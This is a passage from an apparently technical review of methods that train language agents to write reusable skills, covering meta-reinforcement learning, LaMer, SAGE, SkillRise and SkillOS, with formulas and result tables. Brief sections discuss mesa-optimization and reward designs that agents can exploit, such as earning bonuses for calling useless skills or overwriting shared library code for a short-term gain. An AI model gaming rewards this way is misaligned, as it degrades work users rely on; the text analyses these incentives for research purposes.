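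Sharing one library among all the attempts would remove this advantage, because every attempt would have the same tools. Moving libraries between agents, as in context swapping, should also weaken the advantage, but this might fail if the libraries became so different that agents couldn't use each other's tools. A developer who wants an agent to ignore later tasks therefore has to check how training shares libraries and selects agents, as well as the reward formula.

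### What training rewards and what the agent cares about

The reward formula describes how training changes the agent's weights, but it doesn't determine what the resulting agent will want, if it wants anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve some objective. That objective may differ from the one used in training. An agent scored one task at a time might therefore care about later tasks, and an agent trained with cross-task credit might write tools purely out of habit.

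Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with a one-step horizon has an incentive to control its current state and reward, but none to control later ones. They point out that a model may still pursue goals that its reinforcement learning never encouraged, for example if developers succeed in giving it a certain character.

It is hard to tell why an agent saved a tool, because it could be imitating human programmers, following its prompt or planning ahead. Researchers could test this by giving the agent the same task several times and varying only whether it expects similar tasks to follow. If it wrote just as many tools when it expected no similar tasks, habit would be a more likely explanation than planning.

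Krueger and colleagues stress that having no incentive to do something is different from having an incentive not to do it. If writing a tool doesn't lower the agent's score on the current task, per-task scoring gives the agent no reason to avoid writing it. But it also gives the agent no reason to protect the existing library. If overwriting a well-tested function would save a step now, per-task scoring would reward the agent for doing so, even if a hundred later tasks needed the original.

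## How does meta-reinforcement learning credit an action with later episodes?

Per-task scoring gives an agent no credit for work that helps only after the current task ends. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over one episode, which is a single attempt, while meta-reinforcement learning adds them up over a trial, which is a series of episodes in the same environment. An action in the first episode can therefore earn credit for a success in the third. The agent also needs a way to carry what it finds out from one episode to the next. The method is called "meta" because training produces a way of learning about a new environment, not just a solution to one.

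### RL² keeps its memory between attempts

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory that it updates at every step. The network's input includes its last action, the reward for it, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The memory carries over from one episode to the next, but it starts empty in each new trial, when the environment also changes. Training maximises the expected discounted reward over the whole trial. With $n$ episodes of $T$ steps each, this is

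$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{nT-1} \gamma^k r_k\Big]$$

where $M$ is a randomly chosen environment and $k$ counts steps through the trial without going back to zero when a new episode starts. With $n = 1$, this is the ordinary objective.

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, explains that the network learns at two speeds. Reinforcement learning changes the weights slowly, over many trials, while the memory changes quickly within each trial. The weights stay fixed during a trial, so any improvement between attempts in that trial has to come from the memory.

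One test by Duan and colleagues uses a maze that stays the same for several episodes. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the target and loses 0.04 points for every step. The best strategy is to explore efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target after that. If remembering the route saves 25 steps in the second episode, it is worth as much as reaching the target.

Another test uses bandit problems, which are like a row of slot machines, called arms, with unknown payout rates. Pulling an unfamiliar arm can reduce reward now but provide information that improves later pulls, a trade-off similar to that of making a tool. With ten arms and 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network collected 83.5 rewards on average, compared with 49.9 for random pulls and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a mathematical strategy designed for such problems.

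Longer trials were harder for RL². With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9 rewards and the Gittins index 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning. In small random environments, RL² beat every alternative with up to 50 episodes per trial but fell behind the best one with 75 or more. Even when the objective counts every later reward, training may fail to identify which early actions produced those rewards.

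### Crediting exploration with the return that follows it

An agent can also adapt by changing its weights. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the agent makes some exploratory attempts in a new environment and uses them for an ordinary weight update. The outer training optimizes the updated agent's performance. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that MAML improves what the update does with the exploratory data but gives the exploratory actions no credit for producing useful data.

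Let $\theta$ be the weights before the update, $\bar\tau$ the exploratory attempts, $U(\theta, \bar\tau)$ the updated weights, and $R(\tau)$ the reward of a later attempt $\tau$. The corrected method, E-MAML, maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\bar\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{U(\theta,\bar\tau)}}\big[R(\tau)\big]\Big]$$

This is the average later reward, taken over everything the agent might do while exploring and afterwards. Its gradient is

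$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{U(\theta,\bar\tau)}(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\big]$$

The first term is the original MAML. The second is an ordinary policy gradient for the exploratory actions, but it weights them by the reward earned after the update instead of the reward they earned at the time, $R(\bar\tau)$. An agent that steps on an unfamiliar square and dies can therefore still get credit if knowing about the square helps it later. According to *MAME* (2019), this was the first attempt to credit exploration for the final return.

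Stadie and colleagues made a similar change to RL². The original already credits early actions with later rewards, but early rewards count too, and they can outweigh the benefit of exploring. The new version, E-RL², labels some episodes in each trial as exploratory and ignores their rewards:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^j r_j \, \chi_E(x_j)$$

Here $\chi_E$ is 0 in an exploratory episode and 1 in any other. The network still receives the exploratory rewards as input. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that setting $\chi_E$ to 0 leaves training with fewer rewards to learn from, but can help when pursuing an immediate reward prevents the exploration needed for a later one.

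Ignoring the first task's reward amounts to setting the tool's cost $K$ to zero in the break-even rule. Any improvement on the second task would then justify making the tool, even if the agent failed the first task. This makes sense for practice attempts, whose results nobody needs, but not for a user's request.

Stadie and colleagues tested E-MAML and E-RL² in Krazy World, a grid of squares that can give rewards, block the way or kill the agent. The colours of the squares and the effects of the movement commands change between environments. E-RL² had the best final scores on held-out environments. RL² did poorly because it tended to find one goal square and then stop exploring. E-MAML learned faster than MAML but ended at about the same level. Stadie and colleagues described E-RL² as the less principled of their two methods and left open whether E-MAML's extra term works by encouraging exploration.

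### How LaMer credits earlier attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language-model agents with a method called LaMer. In each trial, the agent gets up to three attempts at a task, all from the same starting position, and the trial ends as soon as one succeeds. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The next prompt includes these reflections and a record of the earlier attempts.

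Number the attempts from 0 to $N-1$, and let $g_t^{(n)}$ be the ordinary discounted return of an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$, which counts only the rewards from the rest of that attempt. LaMer adds the discounted returns of all the later attempts:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

One discount factor applies between steps and another, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, applies between attempts and is 0.6 by default. A successful attempt earns 10 points and a failed one earns 0. If only the third attempt succeeds, and there is no discount between steps, actions in the third attempt have a return of 10, those in the second 6 and those in the first 3.6. Under ordinary training, actions in the first two attempts would have a return of 0.

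Training also credits the text of each reflection with the reward that follows. The agent writes a reflection after an attempt ends, so if each attempt were scored separately, the reflection's expected gradient would be zero, as it is for a function that an agent saves after finishing a task. LaMer avoids this by including rewards from later attempts in the return.

The agent still has to trade off exploration against early success. In a made-up example, agents get a second attempt if the first fails. A cautious agent succeeds on 50% of first attempts but only 10% of second attempts, because it repeats its mistakes. An exploratory agent succeeds on 40% of first attempts and 50% of second attempts. The cautious agent's expected return is $0.5 + 0.05\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ and the exploratory agent's is $0.4 + 0.3\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, so exploring is better if $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is above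 0.4.

### Worse first attempts, better third ones

The strongest ordinary baseline was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same state. LaMer also uses GiGPO for its updates, so the main difference is that LaMer grouped its 24 attempts at each task into eight trials of three, while the baseline's 24 attempts were independent. Both started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

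The tests included Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), MineSweeper, and WebShop (a simulated shop where the agent has to buy an item that matches a description). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Environment | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
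| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper, LaMer's agent was about 8 points behind on the first attempt and 19 points ahead after three. On WebShop, it was about 6 points behind at first and 14 ahead after three. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much a later success is worth compared with an immediate one. If each extra attempt multiplies the value of a success by the same factor, LaMer is better overall when that factor is above about 0.36 on MineSweeper and 0.33 on WebShop. LaMer is therefore the better choice when retrying is easy, but it may not be when a failed attempt does harm, such as buying the wrong item.

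LaMer's agent doesn't always do worse on the first attempt. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the Sokoban and MineSweeper tests with Llama 3.1 8B, it did better from the first attempt onward. On MineSweeper, it solved 47.7% of boards on the first attempt, compared with 39.1% for GiGPO.

In the table, GiGPO's agent could not see its earlier attempts. Giving it the same kind of memory as LaMer's agent raised its success rate within three attempts to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper, but lowered it to 74.0% on WebShop. Most of LaMer's lead remained, so an agent apparently has to learn how to use this memory.

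The reflections mattered most on Sokoban. When LaMer's agent kept only the records of its attempts, its success rate there fell from 55.9% to 34.8%, below GiGPO's 44.1%. On WebShop, leaving out the reflections made almost no difference. Keeping only the reflections worked best on MineSweeper (80.5%) and WebShop (92.8%), and about as well as keeping both on Sokoban. A short note about what to do differently can evidently be more useful alone than with a full record, which is encouraging for skill libraries.

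LaMer took about twice as long to train as GiGPO, because the attempts in a LaMer trial have to run one after another, while GiGPO's independent attempts can run in parallel. Both methods had the same number of attempts in the comparison, but not the same training time. With equal time, GiGPO could make about twice as many updates, which might narrow the gap.

The best value of $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ was about 0.6 on Sokoban and WebShop and 0.9 on MineSweeper, so developers would have to tune it for each environment. The choice would matter even more for tools. A factor of 0.6 can work well over three attempts, but it would shrink the reward from using a tool ten attempts later to 0.6% of its value.

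### An investment in one task

In a LaMer trial, the agent attempts the same task repeatedly, and its early attempts give it information about that task, such as which squares have mines or which move trapped a box in a corner. The memory starts empty for the next task. A reflection that records the position of one mine can earn as much credit as a general lesson about finding mines, because the return includes no rewards from other boards. LaMer's results therefore don't show that an agent can learn to make skills that help with different tasks.

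The general habit of learning from failure did carry over. On the hardest boards tested, which had more boxes or mines than those in training, LaMer beat ordinary training by about 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four types of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer's agent solved 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. On tasks that involved placing two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. But this improvement was in the model's weights, and the agent didn't save anything from one chore to use in another.

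### Newer results on repeated tasks

The size of LaMer's advantage is uncertain. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran LaMer with the same base model, and it did worse than GiGPO on Sokoban (68.8% against 71.9%) and WebShop (70.3% against 79.7%) but slightly better on ALFWorld (89.8% against 88.3%). Yang and colleagues used the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before acting, while Jiang and colleagues turned it off. This may explain part of the disagreement, but neither paper tests it.

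Yang and colleagues' own method, MAGE, rewards each attempt for improving on the one before:

$$\mathcal{R}_n = R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1})$$

where $R(\tau_0)$ is zero. When these improvements are added up without a discount, the earlier rewards cancel and only the last attempt's reward is left. The objective, like that of E-RL², gives the agent no reason to succeed early. MAGE's agent started at 66.4% on WebShop and reached 100% by the fifth attempt. On Sokoban it rose from 40.6% to 77.3%. The low starting point is again the price, and a user who needs the first answer to be right would have to pay it.

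A third method, ORBIT, provides a stronger test of whether the ability to learn across attempts transfers to new games. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on two others. The reward was the number of successes in three attempts, without discounting later ones, and the agent's only memory was the full transcript. On the third attempt, it solved 55% of mazes, compared with 45% after ordinary training on the same games. In Mastermind, a code-guessing game, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 21%. Each trial still repeated one task, so the agent had no chance to prepare for a different one.

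### From repeated tasks to related ones

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the situation of an agent with a skill library. Each trial contains ten different tasks that share a hidden pattern. In one type of trial, each task is a game in which the agent has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000, and the answer always comes from the same small set. At first the best strategy is to keep halving the range, but after a few games the agent can try the numbers that came up before. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without special training, was still halving the range in the ninth game.

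Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in two ways, rewarding it either for one game at a time or for the total over all ten. In number guessing, the model trained on the ten-game total earned a total reward of 5.78 out of about 10, compared with 3.36 for the model trained on single games. Across six types of game, the average increase was 39%. Some of the gap may arise because the single-game model never saw histories longer than one game in training.

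The advantage was smaller, at 26%, when the hidden pattern was absent from training, and it disappeared in one of the six games. For completely new games, Mittal and colleagues compared their agent only with the untrained model. The agent scored 14% higher, but general practice at text games might account for that.

They also tested whether the agent had become better at gathering information or at using it. One agent played the first few number-guessing games, and another took over with the same history. Using the agent trained on whole sequences for the later games raised the reward in those games by 13% to 30%. Using it for the early games raised the later reward by only 0.7% to 17.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the history better. In this game, an agent has little reason to gather extra information for later, because solving a task reveals its number anyway. Still,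 training across tasks might more readily teach an agent to reuse tools than to make them.

Other recent methods train agents to write down what they learn for use on other tasks. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) trains a model to read a batch of attempts and write general instructions for that type of task. The tests use task types that were not in the training, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising advice. *Connect the Dots* (2026) argues that training tasks should give the agent enough incentive to keep updating its notes and to use them across tasks. SkillRise, as described earlier, credits revisions of a skill document with discounted rewards from later tasks.

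How training combines later rewards can also limit how much it encourages an agent to make tools for later tasks. *No Reset* (2026) trains agents on sequences of six tasks and mixes each task's own reward with the average reward of the tasks after it. If a tool raises the reward on each of five later tasks by 0.1, its credit is 0.5 when those rewards are summed but only 0.1 when they are averaged. Averaging keeps the reward on the same scale however long the sequence is, but it also means that adding more tasks gives the agent no extra reason to make a tool that helps a little on each one.

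## How can training reward a skill for helping later tasks?

Meta-reinforcement learning credits everything an agent did earlier with later rewards. Training for skill libraries can be more selective, because developers know which part of the agent's output is a skill and can check whether a later task used it. SAGE, the AppWorld method described earlier, adds a bonus when the agent reuses a skill on the next task. SkillRise credits each revision of a skill document with the rewards from later tasks. SkillOS trains one model to maintain the library and scores it by how well another model does on later tasks.

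### SAGE's bonus for reuse

Each training attempt in SAGE covers two tasks from the same scenario, as AppWorld calls its sets of three similar tasks. Let $r^1$ and $r^2$ be the two task scores, between 0 and 1, and let $u$ be 1 if the second task uses a skill written in the first and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues define the rewards as

$$R^1 = r^1 + \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\,\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\,u, \qquad R^2 = r^2 + \mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\,u$$

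where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The agent attempts each pair eight times, and training compares each reward with the average for the same task across the eight attempts.

Wang and colleagues also tried two simpler reward schemes. One uses only the task scores. The other adds 1 to each task's reward whenever the agent solves both tasks, with or without a skill. Under all three schemes, skills from the first task stay available in the second. The table shows the two tasks' rewards for each outcome, counting a failed task as 0.

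| Outcome | Task scores only | Bonus for reuse | Bonus for solving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both solved, second reuses a skill | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Both solved, no reuse | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Only the first solved | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Only the second solved, reusing a skill | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 |

The agent solved all three tasks in 60.7% of the scenarios in the main test set with the reuse bonus, compared with 55.4% with task scores alone and 56.6% with the bonus for solving both. Each figure averages three test runs of one trained model, so the comparison doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

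The bonus for solving both tasks gives the first task credit for success on the second, but the agent trained with it used skills even less than the agent trained on task scores alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that because agents rarely used skills early in training, the bonus mostly reinforced solving both tasks without them.

The earlier two-task example shows how this can happen. Writing a tool lowered the chance of success on the first task from 0.80 to 0.75. If the tool is too clumsy to help, the chance of success on the second task stays at 0.80. With task scores alone, writing the tool reduces the expected reward by 0.05. With the bonus for solving both, the expected reward falls from $0.80 + 0.80 \times 0.80 = 1.44$ to $0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.80 = 1.35$, a loss of 0.09. Even if the tool raises the second task's chance to 0.95, the expected reward only reaches about 1.46, and random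 successes and failures can easily hide a gain of 0.02.

The reuse bonus gives a much stronger incentive. If the agent always reuses the tool, the first task's expected reward is about 1.46 with the good tool and 0.80 without one. But the clumsy tool also raises the expected reward, to 1.35. SAGE rewards a successful task for calling an earlier skill, even if the task would have succeeded without it. The results are consistent with this. The agent used skills much more often with the reuse bonus than with the other two rewards, but its success rate on the tasks where it used them was about the same under all three.

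Only part of the bonus is cross-task credit. The bonus in $R^1$ rewards making a skill that helps later, but the one in $R^2$ rewards using an existing skill, which training could also do while scoring each task alone. Wang and colleagues didn't test the two parts separately, so some of the 5.3 points that the bonus added may come from teaching the agent to use its library rather than to add better skills to it.

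### How much of SAGE's gain comes from the library?

SAGE's main result is that it scores 60.7%, compared with 51.8% for plain GRPO. The test set has 56 scenarios, so the gap is five scenarios. The table also includes results for GRPO starting from the same demonstrations as SAGE, and for the SAGE agent with its library emptied before every task.

| Agent | Scenarios completed (%) | Single tasks solved (%) | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
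|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 51.8 | 69.2 | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| GRPO after demonstrations | 51.2 | 66.1 | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE, library emptied | 54.8 | 71.4 | 16.0 | 1,937 |
| SAGE | 60.7 | 72.0 | 12.1 | 1,475 |

About a third of SAGE's gain over plain GRPO remains when the agent has no library. Training conditions may explain some of it, since SAGE used 384 attempts per update and plain GRPO used 288. Plain GRPO's score also varied a lot between test runs, by about 5.8 points either way.

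The other 5.9 points do depend on the library, although the agent solved only about one more task in 168 with it (72.0% of individual tasks, versus 71.4% without it). Scenario completion can still rise if the successes fall in the same scenarios more often. Shared code would plausibly have this effect, because a function that works for one user's request will probably work for two similar ones. The gain matters mainly to someone who needs to rely on the agent for a recurring type of request.

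The library's clearer benefit is speed. It cut the average number of steps from 16.0 to 12.1 and token use by 24%. The 59% reduction in tokens given in the abstract compares SAGE with plain GRPO. Most of that saving remains even when the library is empty, probably because the model learned a concise style from Claude's demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning made the library more useful. The library raised scenario completion by 1.8 points (from 39.9% to 41.7%) after the demonstrations alone, and by 5.9 points after SAGE's training. But much of SAGE's advantage over plain GRPO disappears without Claude's demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with a round of ordinary GRPO that used the skill-writing prompt, SAGE reached 55.3%.

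The main tests also make it unusually easy to find the right skill, because the system uses the benchmark's own labels to give the agent only skills from the same scenario. Real requests have no such labels. Matching requests by the word pairs they share worked almost as well, with 60.1% scenario completion, but requests within an AppWorld scenario have nearly the same wording, and real users will phrase things more freely. When the system instead searched the whole library for skills that seemed relevant to the request, scenario completion fell to 56.0%, and the agent solved only 66.3% of single tasks, five percentage points fewer than with no library.

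On a harder test set, which includes two apps that never appear in training, SAGE completed 32.4% of scenarios and plain GRPO completed 26.9%. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the empty-library test there, so it is unclear how much of that gap is due to the skills.

Training on all three tasks of a scenario lowered scenario completion to 54.8% and raised token use to 2,585. Wang and colleagues offer two reasons. The agent writes most of the relevant skills during the first task, so it has little chance of earning the bonus for making one in later tasks. By the third task, each attempt also has a different library, which makes it harder to compare attempts fairly.

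The reward for longer sequences is also limited because it doesn't count how many later tasks a skill helps. A task earns the bonus for making a skill if at least one later task succeeds with it, so making a skill that helps ten later tasks earns the same bonus as making one that helps a single task. The reward favors a more general skill only because that skill is more likely to be used at least once.

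### SkillRise credits the writing separately

After solving each task, SkillRise's agent rewrites its skill document in a separate phase called curation, in which it can add, revise, merge and delete skills. The document starts empty and is the only thing that passes from one task to the next. Each training sequence has three different tasks of the same type, ordered from simple to complex.

For task $i$ in a sequence of $K$, Lu and colleagues give the two phases different returns:

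$$G_i^{\text{solve}} = r_i, \qquad G_i^{\text{curate}} = \sum_{j=i+1}^{K} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j$$

With three tasks and the default discount factor of 0.6, the first revision gets a reward of 0.6 if only the second task succeeds, 0.36 if only the third does, and 0.96 if both do. The second revision gets 0.6 if the third task succeeds. The agent goes through each sequence eight times, and training compares first revisions only with other first revisions.

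Unlike SAGE's bonus, this return grows with the number of later tasks that succeed, and the agent gains nothing by calling a skill it doesn't need. However, the signal is noisier because a later task can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the document, and that outcome still counts toward the revision's return.

Steps in the solving phase still earn no credit for helping later tasks. If an agent spends a few extra steps finding out that the stove in a simulated kitchen doesn't heat plates, the revision that records this fact can earn credit from later tasks, but the steps that uncovered it can't. LaMer would credit both, because its return covers the actions in earlier attempts as well as the reflections.

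The agent also doesn't decide whether a skill is worth writing. The system prompts the agent for a revision after every task except the last, and the return includes no penalty for the tokens the revision uses. Training can improve what the agent writes, but it gives the agent no practice in judging whether a skill's likely use justifies the tokens needed to write it.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt. ScienceWorld is a simulated laboratory for school science experiments. All the agents started from Qwen3-4B.

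| Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | LaMer | SkillRise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 79.7 | 83.6 | 76.7 | 85.9 |
| WebShop | 75.8 | 77.3 | 74.2 | 84.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 42.2 | 46.1 | 41.4 | 54.6 |

Each test used 128 tasks, so SkillRise's lead over GiGPO is about 3 tasks on ALFWorld, 9 on WebShop and 11 on ScienceWorld. It is unclear whether the agent had a document from earlier tasks in these tests. Lu and colleagues argue that SkillRise leads because training on related tasks together builds common routines into the model's weights faster. If they are right, the table is better evidence for training on related tasks than for storing skills.

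In a more direct test of the document on ALFWorld, Lu and colleagues kept the sequences of related tasks but removed the revision phase, so nothing passed from one task to the next. By the end of training, this version's reward was roughly three points below SkillRise's, while ordinary GRPO's was more than six points below. Up to about half of SkillRise's lead over GRPO therefore seems unrelated to skills. Task variety could be one reason, because the same 384 attempts per update cover 48 different tasks in SkillRise and only 16 in GRPO. These rewards also come from training tasks, so the difference on new tasks may be larger or smaller.

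Varying the discount factor between 0.3 and 0.7 made little difference. Lu and colleagues didn't report results for zero, which would have been the most informative value because the agent would still have written and used a document but earned no credit for writing it. Removing the document altogether shows that having one helps during training, but not that crediting the revisions helps, since a model asked to keep notes may write useful ones without being rewarded for them.

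The agent's skill at revising its document carried over to a different situation, retrying the same task. With the revised document, it solved 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks, 96.1% of WebShop tasks and 61.0% of ScienceWorld tasks within three attempts. LaMer, whose training consists of such retries, solved 91.4%, 94.5% and 46.8%.

### SkillOS trains a separate curator

In SAGE and SkillRise, the same model writes the skills and uses them, so a higher score can come from better skills or from better problem solving. SkillOS splits these roles between two models. The curator adds, updates and deletes written skills after each task. The executor, whose weights never change, carries out the tasks with up to five skills retrieved by keyword search.

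For ALFWorld, Ouyang and colleagues train the curator on groups of ten related tasks, starting each group with an empty library. A whole sequence of edits receives a single reward:

$$r = r^{\text{task}} + r^{\text{call}} + 0.1\,r^{\text{quality}} + 0.05\,r^{\text{compact}}$$

The first term is the share of tasks that the executor solves, leaving out the first task because the library is still empty. The second is the share of the curator's editing commands that are valid. The third is a rating from another model, Qwen3-32B, which checks whether the skills are general, reusable, specific enough to act on, and faithful to what happened. The last term is the average over the group of

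$$1 - \frac{|S_i|}{|\chi_i|}$$

where $|S_i|$ is the length of the library after edit $i$ and $|\chi_i|$ is the length of the text that the curator read before making it. This discourages the curator from copying whole attempts into the library.

Solving one more of the nine counted tasks adds 0.11 to the reward. A perfect rating from the judge adds 0.1, if its ratings run from 0 to 1. The curator can therefore get about as much reward from skills the judge rates highly as from skills that help solve one more later task.

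The next table gives success rates on 140 ALFWorld tasks, averaged over three runs. The trained and untrained curators are both Qwen3-8B.

| Executor | No skills | Untrained curator | Gemini 2.5 Pro as curator | Trained curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 53.1 | 50.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.5 | 59.8 | 63.6 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 | 70.7 | 79.3 | 80.2 |

Training the curator added 8.1 to 9.5 points with every executor, although it had trained only with the smallest one. Each executor was the same before and after the curator's training, so the gain has to come from the skills. SAGE and SkillRise don't isolate the effect of the skills as cleanly. The small trained curator also did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro as curator when the executor was a Qwen model, perhaps because Gemini's skills didn't suit a weaker model's abilities.

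It is less certain that credit for later tasks produced the gain. Ouyang and colleagues retrained the curator on random sequences of tasks, where later success is weaker evidence that an earlier skill was good. Success with the smallest executor fell from 61.2% to 57.3%, so grouping related tasks seems to add about four points. The other four points over the untrained curator could come from the remaining reward terms, or from general advice that helps with any household chore. Success fell to 58.6% without the judge's rating and to 60.0% without the compactness term. The main result had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, which is larger than any of these differences.

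Training also changed how the curator edited skills. At first it almost always added new ones. Later, more of its edits revised existing skills, though it still deleted few. The revisions also became more practical. Early ones often added general tips, while later ones added instructions for what to do when a step fails.

The gains were smaller for single-question reasoning tasks than for agents acting over many steps. With Qwen3-8B as the executor, average accuracy on maths and science questions rose from 69.6% without skills to 73.8% with the trained curator. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that household and shopping tasks contain action sequences an agent can repeat, while the skills that carry over between maths problems are more abstract.

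### Deciding which edits deserve the credit

SkillOS gives every edit in a sequence the same credit, including edits to skills that no later task retrieves. *EASE* keeps a similar reward but trains the curator only on edits that pass two tests. First, a later task must retrieve the edited skill or, if the edit deleted the skill, would have retrieved it had it still existed. Second, on at least one such task, the executor's actions must differ from its actions without skills by more than they normally vary between runs.

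On ALFWorld, dropping both tests lowered success by 4.8 to 6.5 points, depending on the executor. Using the retrieval test alone recovered most of that loss. Training on the same proportion of edits, chosen at random, was no better than training on all of them, so the benefit came from choosing the right ones. But the tests only determine which edits training uses. Whether training encourages or discourages those edits still depends on the reward for the whole sequence, so training reinforces a bad edit selected from a successful sequence.

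*EASE* also complicates the SkillOS finding that a curator works with executors it never trained with. Its tests show that the skills transfer but sometimes lose most of their value. Qwen3-8B scored 39.6% on ALFWorld with no skills and 50.0% with a SkillOS curator trained with Qwen3-8B itself, but only 41.1% with one trained with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

EASE deals with this by giving the curator a running summary of the executor's recent behaviour, such as how often it tries invalid actions. With this summary, one shared curator beat the separately trained ones by 3.4 to 5.0 points and kept an average of 34 skills, compared with their 58. The researchers also tested the edits more directly by undoing them individually and comparing the results. EASE's edits had raised success by an average of 2.67 points, compared with 1.67 for those of the separately trained curators.

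### Methods that don't credit the writer with later success

An agent can benefit from a library even if training never rewards it for writing skills that help later. *Skill1* does use results from later tasks, but only to train the agent to choose skills. The system keeps a running average of the results of tasks that retrieve each skill:

$$U(s) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,U(s) + \alpha\, r$$

Here $r$ is the latest task's result and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so a single success or failure moves the average only slightly. The agent earns a reward for ranking the retrieved skills by these averages.

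Ideally, the reward for writing a skill would also depend on how later tasks turn out, but *Skill1* describes that outcome as "unavailable at training time". It instead uses the reward described earlier, which is fixed before the agent writes and so can't teach it to tell a good write-up from a bad one. The agent scored 97.5% on ALFWorld, and removing the writing reward lowered this to 94.9%. That drop is hard to explain as a loss of information about skill quality. Removing the reward may have affected how the agent chooses skills and solves tasks, which use the same weights as writing.

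In *SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, writes the agent's skills. It turns successful and failed attempts into an initial library of 55 skills. During training, o3 reads failures from the types of task where the agent is still weak and adds skills to address them, until the library has 100. GRPO trains the agent to use these skills but scores each task alone. The agent doesn't need to foresee which skills will help later, because o3 and the people who set up the process do that. The agent reached 89.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO without skills. It reached only 65.2% without o3's demonstrations of how to use the skills, and 84.4% when the library stayed fixed.

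Results like these are hard to compare across papers. Lu and colleagues reran SkillRL with Qwen3-4B as the agent and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer. SkillRL scored about 73% on ALFWorld, 12.5 points below SkillRise. The original agent was Qwen2.5-7B, so the change of model may explain the lower score as much as the method does.

Evolving-RL, another 2026 method, includes the later tasks in the training step. According to Lu and colleagues, it extracts a skill, evaluates it on related tasks, and trains the extraction and use of skills together. Training can therefore count a skill's benefit to later tasks. However, the method needs extra attempts for every skill it evaluates, including those that turn out to be useless.

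### Related tasks, short sequences and small models

Someone has to decide in advance which tasks belong together. SAGE uses AppWorld's scenarios. SkillRise uses labels that come with each benchmark, such as product categories in WebShop. On ALFWorld, SkillOS and EASE both use the six built-in types of chore. Maths problems had no suitable labels, so Ouyang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro tag each problem with its topic, the skills it needs and its common pitfalls, and grouped problems with similar tags.

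Grouping related tasks in training means the agent has much less need to predict whether a skill will be reused. In the break-even rule, a tool's value depends on $p$, the chance that a later task needs it. Training sequences made only of related tasks keep $p$ high, so the agent never has to learn when a skill isn't worth writing. A real user might ask for something only once. An agent trained this way could fill its library with skills for such requests, making the useful ones harder to find.

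The sequences are also short, with two tasks in SAGE, three in SkillRise and ten in SkillOS and EASE. Ten tasks give a skill several chances to help, but many of the tools measured in the earlier comparisons had to be used more than two or three times to save as many tokens as went into them. None of these rewards directly subtracts the tokens used to make a skill. SkillOS comes closest, with a compactness term that penalises a long library but does not account for the effort of writing and testing it.

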